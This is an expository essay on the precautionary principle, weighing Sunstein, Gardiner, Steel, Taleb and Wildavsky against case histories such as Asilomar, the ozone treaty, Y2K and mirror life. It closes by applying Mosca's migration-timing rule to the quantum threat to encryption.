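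Japan's response to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident is a hard test for the strong precautionary principle. Japan shut down its reactors and burned more imported fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated that people then used less heating in cold weather and that more of them died. They cite projections of 130 eventual deaths from radiation and an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. Their figures, extended to the whole country, imply that within about four years higher prices would have killed more people than the accident and evacuation combined. A strong precautionary principle would therefore count against all three options: running the reactors, closing them and evacuating the area.

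That comparison does not settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, because a shutdown cannot undo a past accident. The deaths it caused should instead be compared with those that further accidents might have caused. The figures do show that closing the reactors was dangerous too, which is enough to support Sunstein's argument.

Sunstein thinks people overlook such dangers for psychological reasons. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, trust nature more than technology and fear the risks that come easily to mind. They may also dwell on a terrible outcome while ignoring how unlikely it is, or look at one hazard without thinking about the effects of controlling it. He advises considering all the risks at once but does not offer a replacement principle.

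### Replies from Gardiner and Steel

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered the objection by narrowing the precautionary principle. *A core precautionary principle* (2006) starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is absurdly cautious if applied everywhere. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

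Gardiner therefore borrowed conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. People should use maximin only if they cannot confidently estimate the likelihoods and care little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin secures. The options that maximin rejects must have unacceptable outcomes, and the outcomes under consideration must be realistic. Gardiner's everyday example is someone who insures a house, giving up money they would not much miss to avoid a loss they could not bear.

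Closing Japan's reactors does not meet these conditions. People care a great deal about cheap electricity, and some need it to survive the winter. The closure also did not secure an acceptable minimum. Gardiner's rule therefore does not apply, and the government has to compare the risks in some other way. This answers Sunstein's objection, but it leaves officials without guidance in a case where they badly want it.

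The encryption threat fits the conditions better. Nobody can reliably estimate the odds that a large quantum computer will arrive by a given date, Shor's algorithm makes the threat realistic, and most governments would find the exposure of medical, banking and state secrets unacceptable. Doing nothing would mainly save money. Whether officials care little about that saving depends on its size, so it is still arguable whether the threat meets all the conditions.

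Philosophers disagree about whether maximin is the right core for the precautionary principle. Thalos, in *There is no core to precaution* (2009), argues that people take precautions in many different ways, which can't be ranked on a scale from weak to strong. Buchak, in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), prefers to base precaution on risk aversion, and shows how a rule can give extra weight to the worst case without ignoring the others.

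Even two rules designed for precaution can conflict. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, but would do some harm to animals that drink the water either way. Hansson put the loss of the lake at 12 and the harm to the animals at 5. Maximin chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome. It favours doing nothing, which risks a loss of 12, over treatment, which risks a loss of 17 because the lake may die anyway. Minimax regret compares each result with the best one possible in the same circumstances. It favours treatment, which can turn out at most 5 worse than the better choice, while doing nothing can turn out 7 worse. Hansson thought maximin's choice was the truly precautionary one, but a biologist trying to save the lake might reasonably disagree.

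Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, kept a broader principle and added two requirements, which he together called proportionality. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to recommend a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass the first test. To apply the principle, officials choose a safety target, then look for the lowest standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice.

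Suppose Japan had wanted to avoid large numbers of deaths from electricity generation, and officials had proposed to ban any source for which scientists could describe a plausible route to such deaths. The rule would ban both reactors and coal plants, whose smoke causes lung and heart disease. If coal was the only practical replacement for the reactors, Steel would reject the rule because it would also forbid the replacement. Higher sea walls and better-protected backup generators could make reactors less dangerous without making the country burn more coal. Officials would then choose the cheapest design that met the target. If wind and solar power could replace the reactors without causing comparable deaths, banning reactors would be consistent, though it might still cost more than making them safer.

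Steel's version therefore gives an answer where Gardiner's gives none, and that answer depends on the available alternatives. It also addresses Sunstein's objection, because officials must apply the same test to a precaution's side effects as to the original threat. But it does not specify how safe a society should try to be. The Commission took a similar position when it called the decision about how much risk is acceptable "eminently political".

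### Precaution only against ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that proponents of a technology should have to show that it is almost certainly safe, but only in the small class of cases where harm could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle the rest.

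Taleb and colleagues mainly argue that a society that keeps taking small risks of ruin will almost certainly be ruined, even though each risk may look reasonable alone. If an action carries a chance p of ruin each time, the chance of ruin after n independent repetitions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in ten thousand, this is about 63 percent after 10,000 repetitions and over 99 percent after 50,000. They also treat the harm of ruin as infinite because it destroys the entire future, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. Finally, they argue that doubts about scientific models justify more caution, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely.

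They reply to the paralysis objection with the example of crossing a road. A pedestrian who makes a fatal mistake does not cause everyone else to make it, and others may learn to be more careful. Innovation has progressed because "local failure serves as information for improvement", but nobody can learn from a failure that destroys everything. They would leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary risk management, since engineers have studied its dangers closely and an accident stays fairly local. They also exclude vaccines, and antibiotics used on a limited scale, from the principle. Genetically modified crops do fall under it, in their view, because the plants can breed with wild relatives, spread without control and reach nearly everyone's food.

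Genetically modified crops show how hard it is to decide which cases qualify for the precautionary principle. Cross-breeding and global food chains are good evidence that an error could spread, but an error can spread without being ruinous. Taleb and colleagues describe many ways testing might miss a harm, but they don't set out a specific route from a modified crop to the collapse of civilisation. They think analysts can recognise a systemic risk from how tightly a system is connected, before they know what the harm would be. By that test, a popular new food or widely used software might also qualify. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the modified crops then on sale and found no substantiated evidence that they were less safe to eat than conventional ones. Taleb and colleagues would answer that a few decades without disaster are little evidence about rare catastrophes,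 which is true, but it is true of other new technologies too.

The mathematics also depends on the risk not shrinking quickly. If the first trial carries a 1 percent chance of ruin and each later trial carries half the chance of the one before, the total chance stays below 2 percent however many trials follow. Treating ruin as an infinite cost also fails to guide a choice when both using a technology and forgoing it could lead to ruin. A technology might carry a tiny chance of causing extinction and also a tiny chance of preventing it, for example by stopping a pandemic. If both outcomes count as infinite, multiplying by the probabilities cannot show which choice is better, and Sunstein's problem returns. Taleb and colleagues reject one argument of this kind, that modified crops could prevent famine, because they say hunger has simpler remedies. That may be right, but it is a judgment about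 famine and does not follow from the rule.

A sudden failure of the world's encryption would spread fast and do great damage, but people could rebuild afterwards, so it probably belongs with ordinary risk management under Taleb and colleagues' criteria. Specialists disagree about whether advanced AI threatens what they call ruin.

### The case for reacting

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, made the classic argument against this approach in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, the attempt to predict and prevent particular dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with whatever happens and recover. He argued that people discover safety largely through trial and error. If people may not try anything without a guarantee against error, they will not learn which things are safe, and will be stuck with older dangers that new technology might have removed.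 Sunstein cites the book for its point that attempts to secure safety can increase danger.

Suppose officials can name a hundred possible disasters, each with a 1 percent chance of happening, and guarding against each one costs 1 unit. Full protection costs 100 units, although on average only one disaster will occur. A general reserve of money, skilled engineers and hospital beds would be much better value if it cost 20 units and could deal with whichever disaster came. It would also help against disasters nobody had listed. Wildavsky argued that economic growth builds this kind of reserve, so a rule that slows growth may leave people less safe.

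Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, applied a similar view to digital technology in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He reverses the Wingspread burden of proof by arguing that people should be free to experiment with new technologies and business models unless critics can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. If problems develop, he argues, society can deal with them later. His leading example is the commercial internet. In the 1990s the US government let companies launch online services without asking for approval, and no official could have predicted which would prove valuable. When a regulator blocks an invention early, the people who would have used it never find out what they lost, so they do not complain.

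Resilience requires resources that survive the disaster and enough time to use them. The reserve of 20 in the example is useless against a disaster that destroys it, or one whose remedy takes fifteen years to build. Wildavsky accepted that anticipation makes sense when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Encryption nearly meets these conditions, although nobody knows when an attack will become possible.

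Allowing new technologies by default works badly when proof of harm arrives only after a technology has become entrenched, which is Collingridge's dilemma. Thierer allows exceptions for immediate, irreversible and catastrophic harms, but someone then has to decide whether a danger qualifies before the evidence is available. Taleb and colleagues face the same problem in deciding which technologies threaten ruin.

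### Liability after harm

Liability is the most developed legal form of reacting. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it, and usually knows more about its own product than a regulator does. The government does not have to forecast or approve anything, and makers of harmless products bear no burden. Governments can combine liability with precaution. The Rio Declaration, which includes the precautionary principle, also asks states to develop international law on liability and compensation for environmental damage.

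Liability gives a company less incentive to prevent harm when the damage would exceed what the company can pay. Suppose a product has a 1 percent chance of causing damage of 1,000, and a safeguard costing 5 would remove the danger. Society should want the safeguard, because the expected damage is 10. But a company worth only 50 can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is 0.5 and it will skip the safeguard. Liability alone would persuade only a company worth more than 500, because only then would the expected loss exceed the cost of the safeguard.

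Compulsory insurance can help, since an insurer that would have to pay the full 1,000 will insist on the safeguard or charge more without it. But insurers need some idea of the odds, and may refuse to cover a danger with no record. Private insurers would not cover the full damage from a nuclear accident in the 1950s, so Congress limited the industry's liability in the Price–Anderson Act of 1957.

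Liability also fails when harm is diffuse. If a product costs each of a million people $20, none of them has much reason to sue alone, though a group action may sometimes solve this. Proving causation is a harder problem. A patient with lung cancer may have breathed several companies' pollutants and smoked as well, and a disease may appear thirty years after exposure, when the company responsible has closed.

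Harvest now, decrypt later combines most of these difficulties. The victims may never learn that someone copied and read their messages. The culprit may be a foreign intelligence service that no domestic court can reach. A hospital that kept using old encryption might be easier to sue, but damages would not make a patient's records secret again. Liability for irreversible harm is useful only if it encourages care beforehand. A company that thinks nobody will catch it, or that it would be bankrupt anyway, has little reason to take that care.

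### Measures that both sides accept

Advocates and critics of precaution agree more than their slogans suggest. Sunstein would match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify research, stronger evidence might justify informing the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. The Commission likewise counts funding research and informing the public as precautionary responses. Randall would require less proof of a threat when the remedy is likely to produce new evidence. Wildavsky wanted to increase knowledge and the general capacity to respond. Taleb and colleagues favour barriers that keep failures local, so that people can continue experimenting behind them.

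Both sides can therefore support measures that are cheap, easy to reverse and informative. A small trial, a duty to report accidents or a temporary limit with a review date costs little if the alarm is false. It also creates option value by giving officials better evidence for the next decision. The two sides disagree when protection is expensive and cannot wait for that evidence.

Both sides can accept some measures, such as an inventory of where a bank or ministry uses public-key encryption. An inventory costs far less than replacing the encryption and commits nobody to a new method. Managers also learn which systems would be slow to change, which they would need to know if an ordinary flaw turned up in the old encryption, even if no quantum computer ever arrived.

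## What past early and late action shows

Critics of precaution expect it to produce many false alarms, while its defenders think governments more often act too late. The European Environment Agency, an EU body that collects environmental data, gathered evidence on this question in two volumes, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. The first (2001) has 14 case studies, and the second has 20, according to IISD (2013).

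### Missed warnings and false alarms

edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* lists PCBs, collapsed fisheries and asbestos among the cases in the first volume. Asbestos is probably the starkest. A British factory inspector described the harm from its dust in 1898, but Britain did not complete its ban until 1999. By then asbestos had killed many thousands of people, often decades after they breathed it in.

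The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* volumes are good evidence of how governments miss warnings, but poor evidence of how often this happens. The editors chose only missed warnings for the first volume. They asked industry for examples of precaution that had proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. The agency's web page for the 2013 volume describes the project as illustrating how damaging the neglect of precaution can be.

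In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for the missing cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts. They compiled a list of 88 alleged false alarms, most of which came from a few works, including a book by Wildavsky. Hansen and Tickner accepted a case only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and scientists later had "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk did not exist.

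Of 88 alleged false alarms, only four were confirmed as false alarms. In those cases, the US government arranged extra maize planting in 1971 against a crop disease that did not return, required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, held back food irradiation, and tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu in 1976. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. In most of the rest, regulators had never acted, critics had looked at only one of several harms, or the remedy had created a risk of its own.

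The swine flu programme shows that a reasonable decision can turn out to be a response to a false alarm. A new strain had infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey, and officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government set aside $135 million for vaccine. About 40 million people were vaccinated, the epidemic never came, and the programme caused some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a clearer warning appeared. Others thought distributing the vaccine would then take too long. In the 1957 pandemic, only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before the main outbreaks.

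Four of the critics' 88 complaints survived a strict test. This does not show what share of all precautionary rules proved unnecessary, which would require a list of all such rules. If every unsettled case proved harmless, false alarms would rise from four to about 33. The test also excludes rules that require far too much spending on a real but small risk, a common complaint about precaution. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, but comparing cases picked by editors with cases picked by critics cannot establish that. Their work does show that many familiar stories of needless regulation are wrong or unproven.

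The agency had asked its authors when the first credible warning came, what governments did, what this cost and what others could learn. Similar questions help compare five cases where people acted before the harm was certain.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. Nobody had seen this happen. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone the most worrying experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, to decide what to do next.

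They agreed that most of the research should continue under strict guidelines, which influenced the rules of the National Institutes of Health, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). More dangerous experiments needed more secure laboratories, and researchers used weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The pause delayed most laboratories by a few months, though some experiments waited years for suitable facilities.

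The feared epidemics never came. Officials began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s, and by 1982 patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it as an overreaction. Asilomar may well have been a false alarm, but it did fairly little harm because officials could loosen the rules as evidence came in. Few scientists were involved, and most depended on public grants, so a funding agency could enforce the rules without a new law. The scientists left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union went on to use the same techniques in a secret weapons programme.

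### The ozone layer

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole.

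The first version of the Montreal Protocol only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. It also scheduled regular scientific reviews and let the parties tighten existing limits without negotiating a new treaty. By 1992 they had agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 1996. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell the substitutes too. Poorer countries received more time and a fund to help them pay for the switch.

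In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the Montreal Protocol's cost to the United States at about $21 billion and its benefits at more than $3 trillion. CHE (2013) slides on the second *Late Lessons* volume cite a UN estimate that action from 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. The ozone layer is recovering, but one family of substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

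Ozone is the standard example of successful early action, yet the European Environment Agency included it among its late lessons. Both descriptions are fair, because governments acted before they had proof but 13 years after the warning and after the ozone hole had formed.

### Blinding lasers

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and engineers could see that a portable laser would also burn the retina of anyone looking towards it. The International Committee of the Red Cross held expert meetings on blinding lasers from 1989. By 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a blinding laser weapon, and the US Army was close to buying one. That October governments adopted a protocol banning the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and the Pentagon cancelled the Army's weapon.

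The ban on blinding lasers required armies to give up little. They kept their rangefinders and targeting lasers, even though these can blind people by accident, and could still develop lasers that dazzle temporarily. Nobody has documented large-scale use of blinding lasers in war since. It is hard to know how much the protocol contributed to this, since armies had other ways to disable soldiers and may not have wanted the weapon much. The protocol also does not ban developing or producing blinding lasers.

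### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The EU has required approval for releasing genetically modified organisms since 1990, before any farmer there grew them commercially. Opponents feared allergies, harm to insects and the spread of modified genes to wild plants, but had little evidence of damage. From 1998 to 2004 the EU approved no new modified crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban cultivation without showing that a crop is dangerous. EU farmers still grow only one modified crop commercially, a maize grown mostly in Spain, although Europe imports large amounts of modified soya for animal feed.

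Europe gave up some benefits by restricting modified crops. In a 2014 review of 147 studies from around the world, Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that these crops had raised yields by 22 percent on average and reduced pesticide use by 37 percent. The gains were larger in poorer countries, so Europe probably lost less than these averages suggest. But the restrictions also did some harm outside Europe. In 2002 Zambia refused modified maize as food aid during a severe shortage, partly because it feared losing exports to Europe.

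No comparable harm has come to light in countries that grow modified crops widely, which is consistent with the US National Academies' 2016 review. The second *Late Lessons* volume nevertheless defends the caution. In a passage quoted by The Nature Institute, it compares weak testing of these crops with the weak testing that let asbestos and mad cow disease do so much damage. That comparison supports better tests more strongly than it supports the six years without approvals, and it gives the least support to national bans that need no evidence of danger.

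### The year 2000 problem

In the 1960s programmers saved expensive storage space by writing years with two digits. Many of their programs would read the year 00 as 1900, so an insurance policy running from 1996 to 2000 would appear to end 96 years before it began. Some faults appeared years before 2000. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes a 104-year-old American who was invited to join an infant class in 1992 because a computer read her birth year, 88, as 1988.

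Specialists knew about the millennium bug long before governments acted. In *The Millennium Bug*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (1999) recalls working for a bank in 1986 when its security manager warned that the accounting software it was about to install would start failing in 1999. The board had already approved the software and refused to reconsider, and the manager resigned. Anderson says the bank later spent a fortune on repairs because it had changed the software too much to simply install a corrected version. The case fits Collingridge's dilemma, except that the bank knew about the flaw while changing course was still cheap.

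The New York Stock Exchange had finished its Y2K repairs by 1996, after seven years of work. US federal agencies began coordinated work in 1995, and some still hadn't finished in mid-1999. President Clinton set up a national council in February 1998, and a coordination centre backed by the UN and the World Bank opened a year later.

Engineers knew how to repair the fault. They could expand every date to four digits, which was thorough but meant changing programs, files and connected systems together. Or they could keep two digits and use "windowing", in which the program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This was cheaper but only postponed the problem. Finding all the dates was harder than repairing them, because many organisations had no complete list of their systems and some no longer had a reliable copy of the software they were running.

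Nobody knows what all this work cost. Most of the estimates below come from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The Australian figure comes from Quiggin's *The Y2K scare* (2005), and the British one from Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*.

| Where | Estimated spending |
|---|---|
| US federal government | About $8.5 billion |
| United States as a whole | $100 billion (Commerce Department); $134 billion (the research firm IDC); $150–225 billion (the consultancy Gartner) |
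| United Kingdom | £20 billion |
| Australia | A$12 billion |
| World | $320 billion (IDC); $500 billion (a *Newsweek* journalist) |

In the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), John Koskinen, who coordinated the US effort, preferred an estimate of about $200 billion for worldwide Y2K spending. Organisations would have spent some of this money anyway, since many replaced old computers a few years early instead of repairing them.

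When the date changed, the failures were mostly small. Slot machines stopped in Delaware, and a video shop charged a customer for a hundred-year rental. A few were serious. Thomas reports that a hospital computer system in England miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women, who were wrongly told they were at low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

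### Countries that spent little and suffered little

Italy's official committee on the year 2000 problem first met in February 1999. That November, a British task force advised travellers to avoid the country around New Year, but little went wrong there or in Eastern Europe, where governments had done even less. Small firms that had done nothing also had few problems. Quiggin, an Australian economist who had publicly doubted the danger beforehand, concludes that most of the money spent on the problem was wasted. He argues that organisations should have repaired their most critical systems in advance and fixed the others only when they failed ("fix on failure"), as they do with ordinary software faults.

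Defenders of the spending reply that Italy was less exposed and did more than it seemed. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) compared countries' spending per telephone line, using the number of lines as a rough measure of how much digital equipment each had. Thomas gives its figures as about $195 for the United States, $97 for Italy and $38 for Venezuela, so Italy spent about half as much as the United States on this measure. But the figures appear to cover only 1999, when late starters did most of their work and Americans had already done much of theirs, so the gap over the whole decade was probably wider.

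Late starters also benefited from other people's work. In 1996 experts expected repairs to cost $1 to $2 per line of software, and thought a shortage of programmers would push the price above $4. Better tools cut the cost to a few cents a line. Early testing showed which equipment needed no repair. Engineers had worried about lifts for years until tests showed that the date did not affect them. According to the Senate committee, forecasters had expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips built into machines to fail, but by late 1999 tests suggested 0.001 percent.

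Quiggin asks why Australia did not wait and copy others too. That is a fair question for any one country, but a country could learn by waiting only because others had already built the tools and tested the lifts. Koskinen adds that large banks could not have finished in time if they had started in 1999.

Anderson's survey is especially useful because he published it three weeks before the date, when nobody knew the outcome. He examined the results from Cambridge University's departments and colleges, which run laboratories, clinics and kitchens as well as offices. Some systems needed replacing, but he found no fault that would have seriously harmed the university if everyone had ignored it until January. He thought small businesses were rational to do nothing, but he still worried about large banks, whose central systems could fail in ways nobody could repair quickly.

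This evidence supports early work on large financial and control systems, but much less early work elsewhere. Koskinen himself accepted that many smaller organisations had managed with late, improvised repairs. Computerworld reported an IDC estimate that the world had overspent by about $70 billion, roughly a fifth of IDC's estimate of total spending. Quiggin would put the waste much higher. Nobody can settle the amount, partly because governments made little effort to work it out. Australia's only official review was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

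Managers had reasons to overspend on Y2K repairs. They could lose their jobs or face a lawsuit if they did too little and a system failed, but if they did too much, they could credit the repairs for the quiet New Year. Quiggin thinks the fear of lawsuits helps explain why the English-speaking countries spent so much. Phillimore and Davison note in *A precautionary tale* (2002) that the companies and governments championing precaution against Y2K routinely opposed it for environmental dangers such as global warming. One likely reason is that a company with faulty software would suffer much of the damage itself, whereas the damage from its emissions falls mostly on other people.

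The threat to encryption lacks the fixed date that made the year 2000 problem manageable. Another difference, according to the EFF, a digital rights group, is that repairs cannot protect messages that someone has already collected.

### Why successful prevention looks like waste

If prevention works, nothing happens, just as nothing would have happened if the danger had never existed. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the date fault would cause severe disruption without repairs, and that thorough repairs would have a 95 percent chance of preventing it. A quiet New Year after such repairs is very weak evidence that they were unnecessary, and should lower the official's estimate only to about 49 percent.

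A country that made no repairs would be much better evidence. If it had only a 10 percent chance of escaping a real danger, its quiet New Year should lower the estimated probability that the danger was real from 50 percent to about 9 percent. But if late repairs and borrowed tools had given it a 70 percent chance of escaping, the estimate should fall only to about 41 percent. The dispute over Italy is therefore largely about how well protected it was.

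The historian Zachary Loeb told KSJD (2024) that when people do what is needed in a crisis, others often remember the crisis as a joke. Thomas complains that people now cite the year 2000 problem as a reason to ignore expert warnings about climate change. He led a large consultancy's work on the problem, so he has an interest in its reputation, but he is right that a quiet New Year does not show the experts were wrong.

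The Montreal Protocol avoided this because scientists could measure its effects. They tracked CFCs in the air and ozone over Antarctica, and could see the damage slow and begin to reverse. The best evidence on the date problem came from tests before the deadline. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants to the last day of 1999, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. If more organisations had published such tests, people could have judged the spending much better afterwards.

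### Mirror life

A current campaign aims to stop mirror bacteria before anyone has built one. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth uses mainly one form of each. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins. These last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune reactions, so they could be useful as drugs. A whole bacterium built from mirror molecules might escape the immune system for the same reason, and many natural predators might be unable to digest it. The Congressional Research Service warns that such a bacterium could spread lethal infections through a large share of plant and animal species.

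In December 2024 an international group of scientists published a warning in *Science*, with a long technical report, arguing that nobody should create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. Some of the group had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the group does not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. The Congressional Research Service says mirror life is not yet feasible and that some scientists estimate it is more than ten years away.

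Nearly 100 experts signed a similar statement in February 2025, at a meeting marking fifty years since Asilomar. Conferences in Paris and Manchester followed, and ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, according to Science Focus. None of these steps legally binds a laboratory. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends starting with an international code of conduct and promises from scientists and funders, then regulating the key enabling technologies after more discussion.

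Scientists broadly agree that mirror bacteria should not be made, but they disagree about which earlier research to restrict. Banning mirror proteins would rule out possible drugs, while banning only the last step might leave a determined laboratory with little left to do. The evidence of danger is indirect because testing a mirror bacterium would mean making one, so if the campaign to prevent that succeeds, nobody may ever know whether it prevented a catastrophe.

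### What the successful cases had in common

Asilomar, the ozone treaty, the laser ban and the date repairs all dealt with their dangers while imposing burdens that most people came to accept, or could at least bear. European policy on modified crops is harder to call a success. Four features help explain the difference.

| Case | Few actors | Substitutes | Visible mechanism | Rules people could revise |
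|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Safer bacteria and laboratories | Plausible, never observed | Yes, soon loosened |
| Ozone | Yes | Yes, for most uses | Yes | Yes, soon tightened |
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Other weapons | Yes | Little need so far |
| Modified crops in Europe | Few seed companies, many governments | Conventional crops | Disputed | Yes, but slowly |
| Year 2000 problem | No | Corrected software | Yes, and testable | Yes, as tests came in |
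| Mirror life | Yes, so far | Chemically made mirror molecules | Inferred, untested | Nothing binding yet |

A small group can reach agreement and notice when a member breaks it. Substitutes make a restriction easier to accept, and rules that can be revised limit the harm from a mistake. If people can see how a technology would cause harm, they can test whether it does. The year 2000 problem shows that the group need not be small if everyone has a strong reason to protect themselves. Efforts to restrict mirror life have some of these advantages, but the way it would cause harm remains untested, and more laboratories may become able to make it.

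This evidence is weak because five well-known cases are too few to separate the effects of four features, and such features are easy to notice once a case's outcome is known. The features also cannot be enough by themselves to bring about early action. Leaded petrol, one of the cases in the second *Late Lessons* volume, had nearly all of them in the 1920s. A few American companies controlled the additive, engineers knew that alcohol could do the same job, and doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. Public health experts warned against leaded petrol in 1925, but the last country to sell it for cars, Algeria, did not stop until 2021.

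## How migration time sets the date to start

Engineers replacing encryption have no fixed deadline to count back from, unlike programmers preparing for the year 2000. In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, the Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca (2015) warned that systems meant to keep long-term secrets must migrate even sooner than others. His rule for when to start uses three numbers.

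Let X be the number of years the information must stay secret, Y the number of years migration takes, and Z the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. An organisation that starts migrating today will send its last message under the old encryption in Y years, and that message must stay secret for another X years. If X + Y is greater than Z, an attacker will be able to read some messages while they still need to be secret. To avoid this, the organisation must finish migrating at least X years before the attack becomes possible, and start Y years before that.

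### Harvest now, decrypt later

Shelf life matters because an attacker can collect messages long before being able to read them. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker gains access to the traffic, for example by tapping a fibre-optic cable or getting help from an internet provider. A passive tap does not alter the messages, so neither side notices it.
2. The attacker stores the encrypted data along with the handshake, the opening exchange in which two computers agree on a key.
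3. The attacker waits, possibly for decades, until a large enough quantum computer exists.
4. The quantum computer works out a private key from the public values in the handshake. An ordinary computer then derives the shared key and decrypts the data.

Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026), in *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*, simulated the attack on four common internet protocols. They had no quantum computer, so they altered the software to log the private keys that a quantum computer would recover. With those keys and the recorded traffic, they could decrypt the data every time. Once an attacker has the recording, breaking the key is therefore the only hard step left.

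In some older systems a single long-term key protects every connection to a server, so breaking it opens everything the attacker has recorded. Newer protocols create fresh keys for each connection, which is called forward secrecy, so the attacker must break each connection separately. Some can also change keys during a connection. In one of the team's tests, reading a whole 5-megabyte transfer would have meant breaking 37 keys. At an hour per key, that would take 37 hours of quantum computing instead of one. An attacker who wanted only a password sent at the start would still need to break only one key.

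### An example from the end of 2026

In a hypothetical example, a ministry's messages must stay secret for 10 years, migration takes 7 years, and a quantum computer able to read the messages arrives at the end of 2035, 9 years from now. The secrecy period (X) plus the migration time (Y) is 17 years, far more than the 9 that remain. The ministry should have finished migrating by the end of 2025, 10 years before the computer arrives, and started 7 years before that, by the end of 2018.

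Starting now is still worthwhile. The ministry would finish migrating at the end of 2033, and everything it sent after that would be safe. Messages sent before the end of 2025 are also safe, because they will no longer be sensitive in 2035. Nothing can now protect messages from 2026 that someone has already recorded. Messages sent over the next seven years are at risk until the new encryption reaches the systems that carry them.

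If the whole ministry switched over on the last day, eight years of messages would be exposed. Eight years is also the amount by which X + Y exceeds Z, which *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026), a migration framework for large networks, calls the timing margin. If the ministry instead extended protection evenly over the seven years, about four and a half years' worth of messages would be exposed, and it could reduce the harm further by protecting its longest-lived secrets first. If it waited three more years to start, it would finish in 2036, and for the last year an attacker could read any messages still unprotected almost as soon as they were sent.

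The start date varies greatly between organisations. Blanco-Romero and colleagues put the shelf life of health records at 25 to 50 years. Even at 25 years, a hospital would have had to finish migrating by 2010, long before the US standards agency published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) gives a shelf life of roughly 5 to 10 years for payment card data and a migration time of months to two years for cloud systems. A payment company whose data has a five-year shelf life and whose migration takes one year could start as late as the end of 2029.

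### Why signatures can usually wait longer

A digital signature doesn't conceal information, so an attacker has no reason to record one and decrypt it later. To impersonate a bank, the attacker must use a quantum computer to work out the private key behind the bank's signatures, then find a browser that still accepts them. The forgery fails if every browser has stopped accepting the old signatures by then, so the calculation doesn't need to include shelf life. With the same seven-year migration and the same threat in 2035, the work must start by the end of 2028 to finish by the end of 2035. That start date is ten years later than the one for the ministry's encryption.

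a16z crypto's *Quantum computing and blockchains* points out that a signature cannot be a quantum forgery if people know it predates quantum computers that can forge signatures. But someone with such a computer in 2036 could forge a contract and date it 2030, so anyone relying on an old contract would need independent evidence of when the parties signed it.

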